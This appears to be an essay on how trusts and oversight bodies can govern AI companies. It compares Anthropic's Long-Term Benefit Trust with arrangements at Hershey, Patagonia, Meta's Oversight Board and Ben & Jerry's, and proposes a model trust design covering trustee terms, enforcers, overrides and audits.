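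The outsiders at risk also differ. Hershey's workers were voters, lived close together and knew what they stood to lose. A dangerous model might harm people anywhere, and an elected official in Pennsylvania or California has less to gain from protecting hospital patients in Kenya than from protecting local voters. If delaying a model threatened jobs in San Francisco, the same local pressure could lead officials to favour releasing it.

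Klick and Sitkoff describe a less obvious danger, which is that a trust that needs a company's dividends can distort the company's decisions even if everyone involved is honest. Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about the school's income that, after the Second World War, he rationed chocolate and built silos for cocoa beans instead of expanding. Anthropic's trust avoids this danger because its share pays nothing. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't avoid it, though its stake is more likely to favour speed than caution.

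### Patagonia and Organically Grown Company

Two American companies have used purpose trusts more like Anthropic's. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor-clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave all Patagonia's voting stock to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The voting stock was 2% of the company. The other 98% went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on fighting climate change and protecting land.

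Like Anthropic, Patagonia separates votes from profits. The trustees can protect the company's values without depending on its dividends, and the nonprofit has no vote it could use to demand larger ones. But the Chouinard family still guides the trust and chooses its leaders. That makes sense while the Chouinards are alive and trusted, but it means the trustees have not yet had to stand up to the people who created the trust. A protector or an enforcer would add little independence if the family chose that person too.

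Organically Grown Company, an Oregon distributor of organic fruit and vegetables, spread control more widely. It began moving its shares into a purpose trust in 2018, a year before Oregon passed its stewardship trust law. A protector committee represents the company's growers, employees, customers, investors and community allies, and oversees the business on the trust's behalf. A separate enforcer can object if the committee departs from the trust's purpose. Investors can earn a return but do not control the company.

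This arrangement gives outsiders more of a voice than the other cases do. A farmer on the committee knows whether the company pays fairly and on time, and will hear from other farmers if it doesn't. Anthropic could find representatives for its customers and staff in the same way. It would be harder to find someone to represent everyone a dangerous model might harm, because most of those people have no dealings with the company and don't know they are at risk. A hospital association might reasonably represent patients.

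The committee's members also want different things, which makes the committee hard for any one group to capture but can slow its decisions. A vegetable distributor can usually wait for its committee's next meeting, but an AI company whose rival will release a similar model in two months might not be able to.

Both companies are much smaller than an AI developer. Patagonia was worth about $3 billion when the Chouinards gave it away, and Anthropic's public offering raised 27 times as much. The Chouinards also had no outside shareholders to persuade. AI companies need money, whereas Patagonia shows that an owner who doesn't need it can give up both profit and control.

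### The trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. To keep Meta's managers from controlling the board's budget, the company created an irrevocable Delaware trust in 2019 and put in $130 million. It promised another $150 million in 2022.

The trust pays the board's members and staff, so a Meta executive who dislikes a ruling cannot immediately stop their salaries. The trustees formally appoint the members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about posts. These protections address two of the pressures on Anthropic's trustees. Their pay comes from an arrangement with the company, and their fellow trustees can decline to renew them for any reason.

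The Oversight Board's insulation from Facebook has worked at least some of the time. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The Oversight Board upheld the suspension that May but said it could not be open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook changed the suspension to two years.

The board's decisions bind Meta only on the posts and accounts it reviews. Meta must respond to its recommendations on general policy but need not follow them. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily. The trust ensured that the board had the money to do this work, but did not give it the power to stop the changes.

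An AI company could let a similar body rule on individual releases, which would be a much stronger check than letting it comment on safety policy. Speed would be a problem, since an ordinary Oversight Board case can take around 90 days. The review would also have to happen before the release, when the company controls nearly all the evidence, because the company cannot undo an attack on a hospital carried out with its model in the way that Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed.

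The trust's money also runs out. Meta cannot take back what it has already given, but it can decide how much more to give, if any. A board that needs another $100 million in two years has a reason to avoid a fight now, even if no executive ever mentions funding. Anthropic's Class T share does not need renewing, so the trustees' right to elect directors doesn't depend on what the company chooses to provide, even if their staff and information do.

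## Designing a trust that is independent and still answers to someone

A trust that controls an AI company can fail in at least four ways. Managers can win over the trustees until they approve whatever the managers propose, which is known as capture. The trustees can abandon the purpose, either by selling their votes or by pursuing a cause of their own. They can be passive, re-electing the board every year without asking questions. Finally, the founders or investors can get rid of trustees for doing their job well.

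Protection against one failure often invites another. If trustees are easy to dismiss, idle ones won't last, but neither will brave ones.

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that trustees may do too much, not only too little, as most critics of such arrangements expect. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts in private. Then in July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission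 Wall Street can veto*, estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though the licensing decision was probably not the only cause.

In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls forever, so the directors had harmed investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". (Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

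It isn't clear which of the four failures this was. Unilever accused the board's chair of a reckless focus on one conflict, which sounds like abandoning the purpose. The directors said the sales were inconsistent with the social mission, so in their view an owner had defeated guardians who were doing their job. The parties to a dispute like this will rarely agree on which failure occurred, so a good design needs someone neutral to decide.

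### Choosing trustees and keeping them

A trust would be harder to capture if outside bodies appointed some of its trustees. A hospital association might choose one trustee and a national academy of sciences another, without needing the company's approval.

The drawback is that trustees may feel loyal to whoever appointed them, and the appointing body may have its own reasons to please an AI company, such as a research grant. It may also fail to choose anyone, so the other trustees should be able to fill the seat after, say, sixty days. As a rule of thumb, two outside seats out of five seems about right to me, because outsiders can't take over the trust but one who objects has a possible ally.

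#### How long trustees should serve

Morley and colleagues gave Anthropic's trustees one-year terms so that their fellow trustees would re-evaluate them often. If all five terms end within the same year, whoever controls appointments can replace every trustee that year. Anthropic's trustees make the appointments themselves, so if a majority vote is enough, three who agree with one another could decline to reappoint the two who disagree with them.

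If five trustees each serve a single five-year term, with one term ending every 31 December, someone who gains control of appointments must make three to have a majority. This takes about two years if they gain control on 30 December, because they can make the first appointment the next day and the other two at one-year intervals. If they have just missed an appointment, it takes almost three years.

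Staggered terms also make an existing bloc less secure. When one member of a three-person bloc finishes their term, the remaining four trustees are split two against two, and neither side can choose the successor alone. An outside appointor could break the tie. Because nobody can serve twice, colleagues cannot punish a dissenter by refusing to renew their term.

These calculations assume that trustees stay, but Anthropic's trustees often haven't. The trust made three appointments between January and October 2026. If every replacement began a new five-year term, several terms might soon end together, so replacements should serve only the rest of their predecessor's term. The Federal Reserve has this rule for its governors' staggered 14-year terms. Even so, presidents usually appoint more governors than the schedule of terms would require, because so many leave early.

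One-year terms are better for a new trust, when nobody knows which trustees will be diligent and a bad choice does little harm. The trust could switch to longer terms when it gains a majority on the company's board, because trustees may then need protection if their decisions anger powerful people. Anthropic plans staggered three-year terms for the company's directors after the founders' special share ends, which The Standard compares to US Senate elections. Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms, although they are at least as likely as the directors to need protection.

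#### Removal by a court

Long terms make it harder to remove a trustee who is corrupt or never turns up. A court should be able to remove a trustee for causes listed in the trust document, such as taking money from an interested party or missing half the meetings in a year. This deals with trustees who abandon the purpose and those who are most blatantly idle.

Letting a judge remove trustees on listed grounds reduces their independence only a little, because the judge has no stake in the model's release. But a rich company could still threaten a trustee with an expensive lawsuit, so the trust should pay for the trustee's defence unless the judge finds bad faith. The list must also leave out disagreement with fellow trustees or stockholders, since Delaware's default rules could otherwise allow removal for it.

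### Who watches the trustees

An independent enforcer, such as a retired judge or a legal nonprofit, would have no money at stake in a model release, unlike the company and the stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust. The enforcer would read the trustees' papers and sue the trustees if they sold their votes, ignored the trust's purpose or failed to consider a serious danger at all.

An enforcer needs its own budget. Complex litigation can cost millions of dollars, and an enforcer who has to ask the company for the money will be able to bring only the cases the company supports. An enforcer could also threaten the trustees' independence by treating every decision they make as a breach, in effect becoming another trustee. The trust document can limit this by barring claims that a decision was merely unwise. The opposite risk is that the enforcer draws a salary and does nothing. Requiring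 the enforcer to answer every serious complaint from the public in writing would help a little.

A trust protector can act faster than a court because it doesn't need a judge. The trust document might let the protector dismiss trustees, fill empty seats or approve amendments. That would be useful if a foreign government had bribed a trustee the week before a vote. But trustees depend on a protector who can dismiss them, so anyone who captures the protector also captures the trust. It seems safer to let the protector block amendments and break tied appointments, but not dismiss trustees. A protector with those powers mainly protects an effective trust from being removed.

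### What the trustees know and what they publish

Trustees need a right to see the test results themselves and to speak privately with the people who ran the tests, so that they don't have to rely on managers' briefings. The trust also needs its own staff. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives its trust modest funding for its expenses, which probably doesn't pay for many researchers.

Information and staff help protect a trust against both capture and idleness, and they make it more independent if the company controls neither the information nor the staff. The danger is that the trust's staff may hope for better-paid jobs at the company.

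An outside auditor can check the company's safety tests, so that the trustees know whether to believe the results they have read. An auditor can also check whether the trustees attended meetings, declared gifts to their employers and received the papers the company owed them. Neither audit reduces the trustees' independence much, as long as the auditor of the trust examines procedure and does not review the trustees' judgment. The enforcer should choose that auditor, because an auditor who wants to be rehired by the trustees will be lenient with them.

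Publishing the trust agreement has almost no downside and makes several other protections work. Even corporate governance scholars Fried and Reiter had to describe the vote needed to overrule Anthropic's trustees as an "unspecified" supermajority.

In an annual report, the trustees would name the directors they elected, give their reasons, and state how often the company refused them information. Having to write down their reasons would make it harder for them to re-elect a board without any. Such a report would also have made clear which of Anthropic's directors the trust elected and which the stockholders did. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among the four trust-appointed directors as of April 2026, and Chris Liddell among the stockholders' choices. This agrees with Kingston's later guess.

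Reports also have drawbacks. Trustees may avoid appointing a controversial director whom they would have to defend in public, and managers may tell trustees less if they expect it to become public. Delaying publication of sensitive passages for a year would reduce both problems.

### Overriding and reviewing the trust

Fried and Reiter favour an override, which they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that trustees will push the company in a direction but "can't go too far", because they don't want investors to throw them out. The paper adds that investors probably wouldn't use the override when humanity was really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism.

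This argument is reasonable when trustees are clearly irrational. It is weaker in the case of the dangerous model, because people disagree about whether the danger is serious, and investors who would lose money from a delay will believe the sceptics. The paper also predates the listing. If the override now belongs to the founders and employees, it no longer gives outside investors the protection that Fried describes.

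A delayed override would keep a check on the trustees while removing much of the threat to their independence. Those who want to change the trust would have to vote twice, with a wait in between, and the trustees' decisions would stand in the meantime. The wait should last longer than the decisions it protects. If the trustees' directors have delayed a model by six months, the founders could still release it sooner after a three-month wait, but not after a twelve-month one. Requiring several classes of stockholders to agree adds further protection. The drawback is that a corrupt or deluded group of trustees would keep its power for longer.

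A periodic review deals with problems that develop slowly, such as an outdated list of expertise. Every five years an outside panel could examine the trust and publish advice, to which the trustees and the company would have to respond. Because a review gives anyone who wants a weaker trust a date to organise around, the trust should continue automatically after each one, and any change should still require the override or the trustees' consent.

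### A model design

Suppose an imaginary AI company, Larch, combines most of these tools. The table sets its trust beside the known terms of Anthropic's.

| Subject | Larch's trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the five trustees | Trustees fill three seats, a hospital association one and a science academy one | Trustees fill every seat after consulting the directors and chief executive |
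| Terms | Five years, once only, with one ending each year | One year, which the other trustees can renew |
| Removing a trustee | Only a court, for listed causes | A court can; other rules unpublished in early October 2026 |
| Enforcer | A retired judge, whom the science academy appoints | The company and long-term groups of stockholders |
| Money | An endowment that Larch cannot take back | Modest funding from the company |
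| Information | Direct access to tests and staff; an arbitrator rules on any refusal within five days | A broad right to ask, which the company can refuse for certain reasons |
| Directors | Four of seven, without anyone's consent | Three of seven freely, and a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Releases | Can hold any release for 30 days | Approves some Risk Reports |
| Override | Two-thirds of founders, of employees and of public investors, voting twice, a year apart | Reportedly the founders and employees together |
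| Publication | The agreement, yearly reasons, a yearly audit and a five-yearly review | Names of new trustees; agreement unpublished in early October 2026 |

The trust would need an endowment of about $233 million, only 0.3% of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Twelve staff at $400,000 each would cost $4.8 million a year, the trustees $1 million, the enforcer's office $1.5 million, and audits and outside tests $2 million. The endowment would cover the total of $9.3 million by paying out 4% a year.

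Now Larch builds the model that finds flaws in hospital software, and its managers plan to release it in three weeks.

Outsiders appoint two of the five trustees without any say from the managers, so managers seeking a majority must either persuade one of those two or win over all three of the others. This protects the trust reasonably well against flattery and favours, but poorly against a mistaken belief that everyone shares. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei likewise says that the company has far more influence on others when it is at the frontier. He may be right, but trustees who believe this could approve nearly any release for fear of falling behind, and in a small field, outside appointers may well choose people who believe it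 too.

Suppose instead that the trustees abandon the purpose and choose directors who will never release another model. If they took a bribe, the enforcer can prove it and a judge can remove them. If they are sincere, the enforcer will probably lose, and the override takes at least a year, during which Larch could run out of money. This is the design's worst weakness, and it exists because the same rules protect a justified delay.

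Trustees who do nothing would have trouble hiding it for long. The auditor would report that they never opened the test results, and the enforcer could ask a court to make them consider the matter. But the release is in three weeks and the next audit may be ten months away, so these tools are much better at catching repeated neglect than a single lapse. Trustees determined to avoid the work could also hide this by having their staff write an excellent report.

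If the founders want to remove the trustees after the trustees act, they must persuade two other classes of stockholders and then wait a year. The 30-day hold gives the trustees time to replace directors before the release, and the six-month delay ends before the second vote. The founders might try to avoid the trust's control by moving the model into another company, so Larch's charter must also let the trust block mergers and transfers of its models, though no clause can stop the staff from resigning in protest.

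Larch's trust is harder to capture or remove than Anthropic's, but Anthropic can correct a bad trust more quickly, which has some value while nobody has much experience with trusts like these. Larch's caution also slows it down in ordinary times. Fried warned Gioino that even at Anthropic, getting the trust's agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, and a 30-day hold causes much more delay.

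Founders willing to sign may also be hard to find. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, and neither adopted anything like a trust with power over investors. Fried thinks somebody might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years.

### Whether private design can be enough

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, wrote after OpenAI's crisis in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. In a 2020 article, he and Lucian Bebchuk had argued that directors favour stockholders because stockholders appoint them and because their pay is tied to the share price.

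A trust is a fairly good answer to his 2020 argument, since the trustees own no shares and the directors they choose aren't appointed by investors. It doesn't answer the one about cash. No trust deed can make investors fund the next data centre, and according to a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, employees with stock also have reasons to care more about profit than the mission. The best reply is that the need for cash varies. A company with money in the bank can withstand a disagreement with its investors, so a safety trust should probably care about the company's reserves as well as its models. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Tallarita what would make a safety commitment last when it is in stark tension with profit, and large reserves seem to be part of any answer.

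#### Those who want binding rules

A remark by Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, lends some support to Toner and McCauley, the former OpenAI directors who called for government regulation. He told TIME in 2024 that the public benefit form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". A trust makes the board more likely to use that flexibility well but doesn't require it to.

I think Fried and Reiter make the better argument for regulation, although their paper is mostly about investors. A guarded company's restraint does limited good if unguarded rivals take the business it gives up. In the running example, the company delays its model by six months, but a rival releases a similar one after two. Hospitals therefore get two months to repair their software before somebody sells a tool that can break into it, instead of the six they would get if a rule bound both companies.

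Defenders of private governance can reply that governments are slow and understand the technology less well than companies do, and that two months of repairs are still worth having. A well-governed company might also help get better laws passed. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei says it played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, and argued for a stronger version. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill.

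#### Those who fear unelected trustees

Fried and Reiter call people like Anthropic's trustees "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. The complaint also has a democratic version. If AI may change everybody's life, it is strange for five unelected people to decide what the long-term benefit of humanity requires, especially when a founder's company chose the first five.

But without the trust, the founders or the investors would decide instead, and the public didn't choose them either. The trustees can only pick directors, so they have less power over people's lives than the managers do. This answers the claim that a trust makes things less democratic, but it doesn't make the trust democratic. A seat for a hospital association would be a small improvement. A trust that began to decide questions such as which countries may use a model would need much better credentials than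 a good appointment process provides.

#### Investors who want ordinary control

Some investors would prefer the usual arrangement, in which the owners choose the board. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warns investors in its filing of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The warning covers long-term interests, which undermines the idea that safety always pays in the end. Unilever's stockholders had a similar problem, since they had never asked to fund a position on Israel.

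Buyers of Anthropic's shares had at least been warned, and could pay less or buy something else, though savers whose pensions are in index funds had less choice. More importantly, ordinary shareholder control can also harm people. Stavros Gadinis gave La Nación the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. If the buyer of an AI company were equally unsuitable, the sale might harm many people who had never owned a share.

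Investors have a stronger case when they ask for protection against dishonest or reckless trustees. Larch provides that protection through a court and a slow override. A quick override would let investors reverse the decisions that the trust exists to make.

### What audit laws and embedded evaluators add

Illinois has an audit law for AI companies. Its main advantage over a company's own promises is that the company can't repeal it. But a federal law that overrode state rules, as Anthropic's draft bill would have done in part, might remove audit requirements like Illinois's, depending on its wording.

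Audits have limits long known from financial auditing. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to report favorably, and one who checks whether the company followed its own safety plan may say little about whether the plan was good. A yearly audit would also come too late for a model three weeks from release.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could be quicker because they can watch a model develop. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them regardless of what other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Outsiders can be useful even when they broadly agree with the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report it reviewed but affirmed that the risk was low.

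The company's promise to host embedded evaluators is voluntary, so it can end the arrangement or make their work difficult. If the evaluators report only to the managers, the trustees will get the managers' version of the findings. Reporting directly to the trustees as well would fill the largest gap in the trustees' knowledge, and the trustees could then insist on renewing the appointment of an evaluator whom the managers had come to dislike.

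All of these measures check the company, not the trustees. An audit law for AI developers would not ordinarily cover a trust that holds a share in a developer, and evaluators who work alongside the engineers have no reason to ask whether the trustees attend their meetings. But the evaluators might indirectly provide evidence against the trustees. If an evaluator warned the trustees about a dangerous model and they re-elected the board a month later without discussing the warning, an enforcer would have evidence to take to court.

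Oversight of the trust itself still falls to the courts, anyone with standing to sue, and the people who hold the override. A state could strengthen this oversight at little expense by requiring any trust that elects most of an AI developer's board to publish its agreement and appoint an enforcer independent of the company. Denmark already inspects the accounts of foundations that own businesses such as breweries.
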